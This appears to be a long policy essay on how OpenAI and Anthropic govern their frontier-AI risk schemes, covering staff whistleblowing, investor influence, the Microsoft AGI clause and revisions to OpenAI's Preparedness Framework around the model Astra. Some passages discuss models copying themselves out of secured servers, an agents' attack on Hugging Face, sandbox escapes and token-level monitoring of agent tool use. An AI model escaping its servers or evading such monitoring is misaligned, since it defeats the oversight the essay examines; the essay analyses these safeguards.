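Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's public record appears to credit employee feedback with changing a level, a test or a consequence. In OpenAI's change log for the Preparedness Framework, the entries on thresholds and risk fields mention no staff proposal. Anthropic's logs are more detailed, and three of their entries come close to crediting employee feedback with such a change.

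In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six. It had found that the shorter interval forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and improving their methods. Someone on those teams presumably raised the problem, but Anthropic doesn't mention consulting staff. If staff feedback did prompt the change, it led to less frequent testing, though perhaps to better tests.

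In April 2026, Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated AI research after "readers" noticed an ambiguity. Its wording about doubling the rate of progress could have meant that AI's overall capabilities were improving twice as fast, or that researchers had become twice as productive, which doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. Anthropic chose the first meaning. Some of the readers may have been employees, but Anthropic doesn't identify them.

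Anthropic revised the same threshold in July 2026 because of issues that had "come up in discussion". It didn't say who had taken part.

These logs may understate what employees contribute. Staff write the tests and draft the definitions, so in a sense they change the scheme as part of their everyday work. A change log is also a summary, and a company may see no reason to record which engineer objected to a sentence. But outsiders then can't tell whether the company listens to its staff or collects their comments and ignores them. A short entry giving the objection, the team it came from and the resulting change would help, and it wouldn't have to name anyone.

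### Many witnesses

Employees may make a scheme more credible even if they never change its text. If hundreds of people know what a company promised and what it did, executives will find it hard to break the promise quietly. Anthropic makes a version of this argument for its redactions, noting that the many employees who see complete Risk Reports can object if the public version leaves out too much.

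The number of readers matters because one person is enough to report a breach, even if most of the staff are too timid or loyal to do so. Suppose each of 200 readers has a 1 percent chance of reporting a breach, and they all decide independently. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. With 20 readers, it is about 18 percent.

Employees of the same company don't decide independently whether to report a problem. They have the same confidentiality rules and often hold the same kind of shares. If there is a one-in-three chance that some shared pressure silences everybody, the chance of a report can't exceed two-thirds, however many people read the document.

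Owning shares is one such pressure, because an employee may lose money if a stricter placement delays a release. OpenAI no longer makes departing staff choose between criticizing the company and keeping their shares, but those who keep them still have a stake in its value. A hidden breach that led to a disaster might hurt the share price far more than a delay would, but many breaches would never come out or do any visible harm.

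Confidentiality is a more serious problem for outsiders who want to judge a scheme. OpenAI (2026) still prohibits current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. An employee can take evidence of a breach to the attorney general, but usually can't show it to a newspaper. The report may lead to enforcement, but the public may not hear of it for months, if ever.

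Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a company has broken its scheme. Hearing no public complaint should lower that estimate to about 1 percent if nine in ten breaches would lead to one, but only to about 8 percent if two in ten would. Confidentiality rules keep many complaints private, so outsiders can infer much less from the absence of public complaints than someone who could see the internal reports.

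The people who remain at the company may also be unrepresentative. Those most worried about its conduct have the strongest reason to leave, and executives can influence who is hired and who receives sensitive documents. The 2026 letter is some evidence against an extreme version of this objection, because more than a thousand people who wanted the means to slow AI down still worked at the companies. But signing a letter that management supports is much easier than accusing management of breaking its own rules.

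Staff also have to know about the channels and trust them. AIWI claims to have evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies. As a campaign group, it has an interest in finding this, but a company could easily test the claim with an anonymous survey and publish the results.

In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated California's act with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that Altman said had reached High in cybersecurity. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. The public accusation came from outside the company, though its staff would have known far more about the safeguards. There may have been no breach for them to report. If there was one, they may have kept quiet, disagreed about what the rules required, or complained in private.

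Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual report on covered employees' disclosures. The report will contain only anonymized and aggregated information, so it probably won't settle a dispute about a single model, but it could show whether employees are using the law.

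## What investors and commercial partners can influence

Investors have few formal ways to change a capability classification. Neither OpenAI's Preparedness Framework nor Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives shareholders or business partners a vote on how capability levels are defined or which level a model is placed in. Microsoft once came close to having such a vote through its joint deployment safety board with OpenAI, but that board dealt with releases and did not define the levels.

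Investors and commercial partners can still affect a classification less directly. A company may consult its investors about the levels, or sign a contract that ties payments to them. Shareholders may be able to vote on the directors or trustees who oversee the scheme. Executives who need funding, or who are about to sell shares to the public, may also anticipate what investors want without being told.

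The best-documented influence is contractual and concerns the definition of AGI in OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft. Influence through consultation is the least documented. In 2024 OpenAI planned to ask investors about its five capability levels, but there is no public evidence of what came of that plan.

### When AGI was a contract term

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording from the 2019 announcement onward.

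Nobody could apply that definition to a contract with much confidence, because "most" work could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages, and a system might meet one of these standards but not another. Yet OpenAI's board had the right to decide whether a system met the definition, so one party could end the other's license by deciding that it did.

The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a different test for AGI. According to Willison's account of the report, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That sum was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI gave investors. Neither company had published the agreement.

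By this test, a system that made great scientific discoveries but earned little would not be AGI, while a popular product of modest ability might be. The test also suited investors, since Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI could pay the early backers everything it owed them. It was not very precise, because an ability to generate profits is a forecast. OpenAI could have claimed that ability years before the profits arrived, and Microsoft could have disputed the claim until they had all arrived. If the report is accurate, this is the clearest known case of a company defining a capability level by what its investors stood to gain.

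### What the expert panel could settle

OpenAI (2025) announced new terms with Microsoft on 28 October 2025. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The two companies also made less depend on the panel's decision, and did so again in April 2026.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
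| Exclusivity of that license, and of Azure (Microsoft's cloud) for access to OpenAI's models by other software | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Limits on computing power if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI | Until OpenAI declared AGI | Not mentioned |

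Under the 2025 terms, the date on which the panel verified AGI could still be worth a great deal of money. OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If that revenue reached $100 billion a year and the panel verified AGI two years earlier, OpenAI would owe Microsoft $40 billion less.

OpenAI therefore had a reason to read the definition generously and Microsoft had a reason to read it strictly. They could have disagreed in good faith about a system that outperformed people at most office work but at very little physical work, and each could have found honest experts to support the reading that suited it. Microsoft also had a reason to want a declaration, though, because it would have freed the company from the limits on computing power.

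The panel dealt with the most obvious fault in the old arrangement, that OpenAI could end Microsoft's rights by its own decision. But the announcement did not name the panelists, explain who would choose them or give the definition they were to apply. In February 2026, the companies said the contractual definition was "unchanged", but outsiders still could not read it. If the profit test remained in force, the experts would have been judging a financial forecast, which machine learning specialists have no particular skill at. They would also have depended on OpenAI for much of the evidence.

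The panel could only check a declaration that OpenAI had already made. That suited the contract, because Microsoft feared that OpenAI would make the declaration too early. With a risk threshold such as High or Critical, the danger is that a company will classify a model too low or raise its classification too late. A panel that waits for the company to declare the higher level would never review the cases that matter most, so outside reviewers would need the power to open a case themselves.

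Microsoft's influence over the procedure seems to have come from a matter unrelated to AGI. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure and, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it did not finish by the end of 2025. OpenAI announced the panel together with Microsoft's support for the restructuring. This suggests that Microsoft obtained the panel partly in exchange for its consent, but neither company has confirmed it.

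On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that the revenue-share payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both concluded that the clause was gone. That is the natural reading for the payments and the exclusive rights, but it is less certain for the research methods, for which the companies announced no new rule.

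A rival investor may have hastened the change. Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI as part of a cloud deal, and Microsoft considered disputing that deal, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Removing the payments was a more complete remedy than the panel. In the example above, the date of AGI would no longer affect what OpenAI owes, so neither company would have that financial reason to argue over the term.

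### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust

Microsoft owned roughly 27 percent of OpenAI after the restructuring, a stake worth about $135 billion, but it could not choose the board because the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director. Anthropic's investors have had a stronger position because stockholders can change the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the directors.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who worked on the trust, calls this provision a "failsafe" that protects stockholders against the trustees. The required share of stockholders grows over time, so the trust is easier to change while it is new.

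Anthropic's public descriptions left out the voting percentages needed to change the trust, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the possibility that investors could overrule the trustees. A later analysis, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found that changing the charter's provisions on the trust also required the votes of at least 75 percent of the board. On a board of five, that means four directors. If the trust had chosen three of the five, at least two of those three would have had to agree.

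Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives the stockholders' threshold before November 2025 as 75 percent of the voting power, excluding certain classes of shares. There was also an alternative threshold, which depended on majorities of the founders' and preferred shares. The site's own automated check rated the entry only partly correct because it omits this alternative, so the figure needs some caution. According to the charter analysis, a separate Trust Agreement, which Anthropic had not published, might also contain other ways to control the trustees.

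Anthropic is changing who holds voting power. It filed for a stock listing on 26 October 2026, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1 percent on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
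| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| A | Public investors and other shareholders | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it |

Class A shareholders will together have 49.9 percent of the general vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so they cannot outvote the founders even if they all agree. The strategic partners have even less say, because their shares gain votes only if they sell them to somebody else.

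Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new structure as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, insiders will largely control a provision that Anthropic's advisers presented as a protection for stockholders. Insiders would have an advantage even under an ordinary rule. If changing the trust took 75 percent of the general vote, outside shareholders could never reach that alone, while the founders would need only about half of the votes they don't hold.

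The seven members of the founders' company include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, who became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four members can decide how the founders' company votes. When a Risk Report needs the trustees' approval, the trustees may have to refuse a request from executives who could help to remove their powers. Whether this has made the trustees more cautious is unknown, and they have appointed respected directors who might resist an attempt to remove those powers.

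### The argument for an investor veto

Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, summarizes a paper in which the law professor Jesse Fried and the doctoral candidate Idan Reiter defend giving investors the power to remove a company's guardians.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, those directors announced that they would not renew the Israeli licensee's license. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their holdings in Unilever. The next year, Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories Israel controls. Fried thinks something similar happened at OpenAI in 2023, when directors tried to remove Altman and lost their seats.

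According to Fried, guardians who know that investors can remove them will push for the mission but stop before they provoke a revolt. They may achieve less in any one dispute, but they will keep their positions. For this reason he prefers Anthropic's arrangement to OpenAI's, though he concedes that nobody has tested it.

This is a serious argument, since a trust that loses its powers can't protect anything. But it applies better to decisions where trustees can compromise, such as a budget or the date of a review. If a model is dangerous enough to require a halt, a compromise that allows a partial release may achieve very little. The argument also predates the public filing of Anthropic's prospectus. Fried had in mind investors who might terminate the trust. If founders and employees now hold most of that power, the trustees have less reason to avoid provoking outside shareholders and more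 reason to avoid provoking management.

### Funding, and what Anthropic tells new shareholders

Investors and partners can also influence a company without voting. In November 2023, Microsoft had no vote on Altman's dismissal, but nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave and join Microsoft. Its willingness to hire them made the threat far more believable. This is good evidence that a partner can help undo a board's decision, but that decision was about the choice of a chief executive. There is no similar public case of a partner or investor changing a risk threshold or a placement.

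For Anthropic, the pressure is more likely to come from its spending commitments. The company has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amended filing put the company's total computing commitments at $895.4 billion. The payments to SpaceXAI alone should reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, whether or not Anthropic has a new model to train on it.

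During a three-month halt, Anthropic would therefore still pay that one supplier about $9.3 billion. It could use some of the idle machines to serve existing customers, and Mowshowitz estimates that it has $131 billion on hand, so a short halt looks affordable. A two-year halt while rivals continued might not be. Executives know this when they decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, even if no investor contacts them. The bills are public, but it is an inference that they would change the decision.

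Anthropic warns prospective shareholders that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at the expense of near-term shareholder value (NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* gives the passage). As a public benefit corporation, it must balance stockholders' financial interests against its mission and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The warning and this duty make it harder for a shareholder to argue that a costly halt was a betrayal.

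But Anthropic also admits in the filing that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. He also thinks it plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Lawyers write risk factors partly to protect a company from lawsuits, so a warning that Anthropic might delay a model does not commit it to doing so.

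The experts who spoke to the Associated Press made the related complaint that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society (ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026)). Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. As of 13 November, Anthropic planned to list its shares that month.

A listing also helps outsiders, because investors in the United States can sue over materially false statements in a registration statement, which gives Anthropic a financial reason to describe its safety practices accurately there. For now, the founders' votes limit what disappointed shareholders can do. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, the board will split into three groups with three-year terms, so shareholders still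 won't be able to replace the whole board in a single year.

OpenAI has different reasons to worry about a listing. Fried told Gioino that if investors balk at OpenAI's structure, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement. That is speculation, but the agreement protects the powers of the Safety and Security Committee, so such a request would matter a good deal for the oversight of OpenAI's thresholds.

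### Whether to consult investors

Investors can fairly expect to be consulted because they bear much of the cost of a halt. They may also know how long the company could finance a halt and which contracts would become a problem. Above all, investors who learn in advance that development will stop at a certain capability level are less likely to fight the rule when it applies. If they object, they can invest elsewhere or pay less for the shares.

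Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and there is a 20 percent chance of a halt that would cost it $50 billion. Investors who don't know about the rule value the company at the full $1 trillion and lose $50 billion if the halt comes. Investors who know the rule and the odds deduct $10 billion beforehand, so they lose only $40 billion. Advance notice leaves them with a much weaker case in court and in public, but nearly as much to gain by preventing the halt.

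Critics of consultation worry that investors will favor levels that make the company look good or trigger late. Impressive-sounding levels that are reached early on a progress scale can support a higher share price. An investor who wants the next model on sale will prefer a risk threshold that is high or vague. The reported $100 billion test is strong evidence that financial interests can affect a definition, although Microsoft negotiated it as a party to a contract rather than just commenting on it. But a pension fund that owns shares in hospitals, banks and power companies would bear some of the damage from a major cyberattack, so it may want a stricter cyber threshold than a partner whose main interest is selling the model.

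Consulting investors about what the company must do at a given capability level brings most of the benefit, and is less risky than consulting them about how the level is defined. A company could decide with its safety staff what counts as Level 3, then ask investors how to pay for a halt at that level. They might suggest a cash reserve, or contracts that let the company suspend purchases of computing power. These would make a halt easier to carry out without making it less likely. If investors also want to comment on the definition, the company could publish their comments so that safety specialists can respond.

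Listed companies find it harder to keep their capability classifications private. American fair disclosure rules generally prevent a listed company from giving important information privately to selected shareholders unless they agree to keep it confidential. Telling a few large investors that a model was about to reach Critical could easily break those rules, so a company that wanted their opinion on the classification would often have to tell the public at the same time.

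## How a scheme is revised, and what OpenAI has changed

A company can amend its capability classification when it finds the scheme outdated or too burdensome. Some amendments make a scheme much looser without changing any level's definition, so a reader who compares only the definitions may miss them.

### Six kinds of amendment

Two kinds of amendment affect the levels directly. A clarification removes an ambiguity and is supposed to leave the same models at each level, while moving a threshold changes which models reach it. Companies have a reason to present a moved threshold as a clarification. For example, if a level requires a model to break into "several" networks and the company later defines "several" as eight, a model that breaks into six no longer qualifies, though it arguably did before.

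A company can also add or drop a category of danger, or change a test, a consequence or the procedure. Any of these can loosen a scheme while the remaining definitions stay the same. The effects of a procedural change are probably the hardest to notice. Suppose the company that built Larch, the invented model, exempts minor updates from review and counts an update as minor if it improves Larch's cyber scores by no more than 5 percent. Without breaking any rule, ten such updates could raise Larch's scores to 1.05¹⁰, or about 1.63, times what they were when the safety group last reviewed it.

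The best way to judge an amendment is to compare what the company must do with the same model under the old and new versions of the scheme. If the new version requires less, the company has loosened the scheme, whichever part it rewrote.

Loosening a rule can be justified. A company may learn that it overestimated a danger, and if companies could never relax a rule, they would write weaker rules to begin with. Some limits are meant to change, such as the industry-wide ones that Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026, which developers could adjust as safety techniques and human capabilities improved, according to Anews. But companies that share such a limit need to agree on who may change it and on what evidence.

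### Duties to review and publish

OpenAI commits to reviewing its Preparedness Framework at least once a year and "potentially" updating it. Version 2 came with a change log of 12 entries, but OpenAI has not committed to publishing a log for every revision or the result of every review. The first review of version 2 was due by 15 April 2026. OpenAI released no new version around then, so outsiders can't tell whether it reviewed the framework and left it unchanged or missed the deadline.

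The rules for the Frontier Governance Framework are firmer because they require OpenAI to publish material changes, and the reasons for them, within 30 days. OpenAI assesses the document every year, considering changes in the law and in models' capabilities, new safeguards, and incidents elsewhere in the industry.

These promises follow legal duties. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The EU's voluntary code of practice requires signatories to keep a changelog that gives the version number, the date, and how and why the framework changed. They must also give the EU's AI Office access to an updated framework within five business days of confirming it.

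Two limits weaken these duties. The developer is the first to judge whether a change is material. At OpenAI, the duties also apply more clearly to the Frontier Governance Framework than to the Preparedness Framework, which contains the halt at Critical. If OpenAI replaced the halt with a duty to monitor the model, it could argue that neither the act nor the code required it to explain why. It would probably announce such a change voluntarily, since it has published both versions of the Preparedness Framework so far.

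### What advance notice adds

The EU's regulation on credit-rating agencies is stricter about timing. These agencies grade how likely companies and governments are to repay their debts, and a new method can change many grades even when no borrower's finances have changed. An agency that plans a material change to its methods must first publish the proposal, with its reasons and the likely effects, and invite comments for a month. It then publishes the results of the consultation along with the new method. It must also review the affected ratings within six months.

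Suppose Larch's developer raises the threshold for Level 3 on 1 March, releases Larch under the new threshold on 2 March and publishes the change with its reasons on 31 March. The developer has met a 30-day deadline, but critics learn of the change only after customers have had the model for four weeks. Under a rule like the one for rating agencies, the developer would have to publish its proposal on 1 March and could not apply the new threshold until April. An outside specialist would have time to point out that Larch is just below the proposed threshold, or that the new definition omits a common kind of attack.

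Advance notice lets outsiders correct mistakes before an amendment takes effect and makes it harder for a company to change a rule to suit one model. Notice afterward still creates a record that journalists, regulators and employees can use, and a company that knows it must give reasons may drop an amendment it can't defend.

Copying the rating rule raises two reasonable objections. A month is too long to wait if a company has just discovered a danger and wants to add a safeguard, and attackers could learn from a detailed proposal which defenses are weak. A company could meet the first objection by letting stricter rules take effect at once and delaying only looser ones. The second is a reason to withhold some details of tests and security controls, but not the definition of a level or the consequences of reaching it.

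The comparison is also imperfect because rating agencies grade other organizations, while AI companies grade their own models. That seems to strengthen the case for advance notice, since an AI company gains more directly from a favorable change to its own scheme.

### From the first version to the second

OpenAI published version 2 of the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, about 16 months after the first version. OpenAI said the update focused more sharply on the risks that matter most and set stronger requirements for reducing them. It consulted outside experts but does not appear to have published a draft for comment before announcing the finished text. The update loosened some parts of the framework as well as tightening others.

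| Kind of amendment | What OpenAI changed | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying a level | Help to novices in biology and chemistry now measured against the tools of 2021 | Firmer, because better chatbots no longer raise the baseline |
| Moving a threshold | Enabling anyone to create a known biological threat moved from Critical to High | Looser |
| Moving a threshold | Critical in cybersecurity no longer requires exploits in all software projects | Stricter |
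| Dropping a category | Persuasion removed; nuclear risks and self-replication moved to research status | Looser |
| Changing a test | Testing at every doubling of effective computing power replaced by testing before deployment, and during development where justified | Looser on timing |
| Changing a consequence | Clause allowing weaker safeguards after a rival's release | Looser |
| Changing the procedure | Safety drills given lower priority; formal reports on capabilities and safeguards added | Mixed |

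In 2023, OpenAI classified a model as Critical if it enabled anyone at all to create a known biological threat. Version 2 classifies the same model as High, so OpenAI can keep developing it under suitable security and release it with sufficient safeguards. The change log doesn't mention this move, but the move follows from the log's principle that Critical is for dangers with no ready precedent, since a known pathogen is not new. The principle is a sensible way to sort threats, but millions of people gaining access to an old weapon could be as dangerous as a few experts gaining access to a new one.

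The change in cybersecurity had the opposite effect, and it soon mattered, because OpenAI has never claimed that Astra could break into all software projects. OpenAI could still have placed Astra at Critical under the second condition, about novel attacks, which did not change.

### Persuasion, nuclear weapons and autonomy

The first framework rated a model Critical for persuasion if it could create content that would convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI described such a model as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. Version 2 removed the persuasion category. Goldman and Kahn (2025) wrote in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

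OpenAI said that persuasion doesn't fit its criteria, without identifying which of the five it fails, and argued that many of these problems need solutions across society. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He agreed that society has to respond to many forms of persuasion, but said that this doesn't excuse OpenAI from dealing with the risk itself, and he pointed to the old Critical threshold. His objection is strong at that threshold, because if OpenAI was right in 2023 that a model at that level could control a country, the harm would surely be severe enough to qualify. OpenAI has a better case for the lower levels, where a model that writes good campaign leaflets could do real damage without killing thousands of people.

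In May 2026, thirteen months after removing persuasion, OpenAI brought it back in another form. It listed harmful manipulation as a systemic risk in the Frontier Governance Framework, which regulators read. The framework sets no capability tiers for this risk, so it has no level that would stop a release. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

OpenAI made nuclear and radiological risks a "research category", which means that it studies them but sets no threshold. OpenAI said that much of the expertise needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so it can't fully study the risk on its own, and that a would-be builder would still have to obtain fissile material. These are good reasons for OpenAI's plan to involve the government, but weaker reasons for having no threshold, since OpenAI also expects nuclear risks to be much more severe than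 radiological ones.

OpenAI split the old category of model autonomy into three. AI self-improvement kept its thresholds, while long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without human direction) and autonomous replication became research categories. In 2023, the ability to copy itself out of OpenAI's servers despite the company's security was enough to rate a model Critical, and OpenAI could not develop the model further unless safeguards brought its score down to High. Under version 2, that ability alone doesn't trigger a halt. OpenAI suggests turning replication into a tracked category in response, which would mean writing the threshold after the model had appeared.

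OpenAI said it did not yet understand well enough how these abilities lead to harm. That is a fair reason not to set a detailed test, because a threshold nobody can measure may never apply or may apply arbitrarily. But a successful escape from a secured server is fairly easy to recognize, so OpenAI could have kept the halt for that case while it studied the rest.

### Low and Medium, and the rule on release

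OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium levels, saying they played no operational part in its work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* concedes that this may be true, since every good model was at least Medium and nobody objected to releasing a Medium model. But the levels helped readers compare models on a scale from no danger to Critical. Removing them is a modest but real loss, because a model far below High now gets the same label as one just short of it, so outsiders have less warning that the next model may reach High.

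The 2023 rules also allowed OpenAI to release a model only if it scored Medium or below with its safeguards in place. OpenAI planned to get that score by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model. Version 2 calls this method "flawed", probably because a model can refuse every question on a test and still help an attacker who rephrases the request.

The Safety Advisory Group now reviews the evidence for each safeguard and judges whether the safeguards together "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This should produce better evidence about the safeguards. But under the old rule, an outsider who saw a score of High knew that OpenAI couldn't release the model, and the new rule has no similar score to check.

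### The clause about rivals

Version 2 allows OpenAI to lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and find that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

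OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards do less good when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose its safeguards stop 95 percent of attempts to misuse a model for biology, and a rival's stop 40 percent. Attackers will tend to use the rival's model, so OpenAI could argue that lowering its own rate to 50 percent would hardly increase the total risk. Its safeguards would still be stronger than the rival's, but would stop only half of the attempts on its own model. If a third developer reasoned the same way, attackers would have three poorly protected models, and fixing the original rival's model would no longer solve the problem.

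The clause's best protection is the duty to acknowledge the change publicly, because critics could then at least dispute OpenAI's reasoning. But nobody outside the company's leadership has to approve the change, whereas Anthropic's trustees must approve a risk report that relies heavily on such a comparison. The clause also lets OpenAI lower its requirements without amending the framework. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause for Astra.

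### Astra, from 7 August to 3 September 2026

In April 2025, critics pointed out a more serious gap. Under version 2, the halt at Critical lasts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, but it described security controls only for High models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI seemed to accept this, since it expected to update the framework "before reaching such a level with any model".

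Astra reached that level first. On the evening of 6 August 2026, after several days of evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. Its announcement the next day listed stricter controls for its more capable models, including isolated testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection of model weights, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these requirements and let the rest continue.

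On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. A significant number of research jobs related to Astra and cybersecurity also remained paused. Constantin described the new monitoring, which checks every token (a short piece of text) that a model processes and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds about 20 percent to the computing cost. OpenAI had applied it to all of Astra's tool use since 7 August.

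On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run, which was training future versions of Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and announced in the same post that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The release began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

| Date | Decision | Who should have made it under version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6–7 August | Critical cannot be ruled out; some Astra work paused | Safety Advisory Group assesses, leadership decides |
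| By 18 August | Framework to be rewritten | Leadership, after the group reviews the proposed changes |
| 28 August | Large training run restarted | Leadership |
| 1 September | Astra designated Critical, safeguards judged sufficient | Group assesses, leadership has the final decision |
| 3 September | Release begins | Leadership |

The right-hand column gives the rule, but OpenAI has not confirmed that it followed the rule. Its announcements used "we" for each decision and didn't name the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive or the board's committee. Constantin noted in August that OpenAI had not said who decided to slow Astra, and the later posts don't make this clear. Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained the decision to reporters on 18 August, but that doesn't show that he made it. Outsiders therefore don't know whether the advisory group recommended a longer pause, or whether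 the directors saw the evidence before the release.

### The evidence for the designation

OpenAI published a fair amount of evidence that Astra was dangerous enough to be classified as Critical. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test with 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

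Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. For the browser, it built an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

OpenAI didn't specify which of the two conditions Astra had met for a Critical rating. If it relied on the first, a browser and an operating system are weak evidence for "many" critical systems, though it may have had more evidence than it described. OpenAI therefore seems to have interpreted the threshold in favor of a Critical rating, against its short-term commercial interest. This makes it harder to argue that the company was trying to avoid the label.

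### The case that OpenAI followed its rule

A defender of OpenAI can point to the framework's wording, which requires a halt when a model reaches Critical. OpenAI did not conclude that this had happened until about the start of September. By then it had listed its controls, tested its safeguards and paused the work that fell short. It had begun taking precautions more than three weeks before the framework clearly required a halt.

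The rule also requires only that OpenAI have "specified" the safeguards, not that it publish them, put them in the framework or get outside approval. The post of 7 August describes many of the controls, and OpenAI may have had a much more detailed standard internally. OpenAI said it "expected" to update the framework first, which is weaker than a promise, and companies often fail to meet their own expectations without breaking a rule.

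OpenAI can also argue that no one could have written a good Critical standard in 2025. It learned from the agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 that it had relied too heavily on sandboxes, and it applied that lesson when protecting Astra. A standard written a year earlier would probably have had the same weakness. The delays also had a downside for OpenAI, which held back a large training run and parts of the release while its competitors kept working.

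### The case that OpenAI improvised

Critics can reply that the rule was supposed to settle the safeguards before the company knew how burdensome they would be. OpenAI had almost 16 months to write a Critical standard after releasing version 2. It also had a clear warning in February 2026, when it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. Instead, it decided which safeguards Astra needed while Astra was waiting for release. The people who stood to gain from the release set the standard and judged whether Astra met it.

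The sequence also meant that the halt never had a clear effect. OpenAI let some work on Astra continue on 7 August because it had not yet classified the model as Critical, and by the time it did, it had already found the safeguards sufficient. If other companies did the same, a duty to halt at a certain level would never stop any work, because each company could finish its safeguards before announcing the level.

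The two-week pause is weaker evidence of a halt than it appears. OpenAI said it paused the training to strengthen its infrastructure after the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI tied a narrower pause to Astra's capabilities, and that one covered only work that fell below the new security requirements.

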